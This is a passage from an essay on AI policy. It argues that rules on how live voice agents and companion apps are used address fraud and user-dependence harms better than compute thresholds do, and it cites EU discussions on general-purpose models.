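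A supporter of compute governance can reply that fraudsters ignore such rules and often live abroad, while cloud companies are easy to find and can cut off a customer. This is a good reason to make cloud companies identify their customers and act on complaints, but a weaker reason to measure how much computing customers use, because fraud uses so little. Fraudsters can also avoid the cloud by running a downloaded voice model on their own computers. Phone fraud would still have to go through a phone network, so phone companies may be a better place to intervene than data centres.

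The risk that users will become dependent on AI companions strengthens the case for monitoring the compute used to run them. A regulator can't tell whether people are talking to a companion app for six hours a day unless the operator reports it. Operators already record session time because they pay for the computing it uses, and regulators could use the same records to enforce rules on use. Session-hours per user would be a far better warning sign of dependence than the number of operations used to train the model.

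Supporters can also say that the thresholds are meant to identify models that might help someone build a weapon or break into computer networks, and that rules on how chatbots treat users don't address those dangers. They are right, and the argument extends to live agents, because a backend that can give dangerous help in text is no safer with a voice added. European officials are also starting to use the framework built around the thresholds for harms closer to those of live agents. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* reports that companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models have discussed harmful manipulation with the Commission.

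For the harms specific to live agents, there is a stronger case for regulating use than for restricting compute, mainly because rules on use don't depend on the price of computing. A government that relied on scarce chips to keep companion apps small would lose that protection once an hour of talk cost 20 cents, but a limit on how long children can use the apps would still apply.
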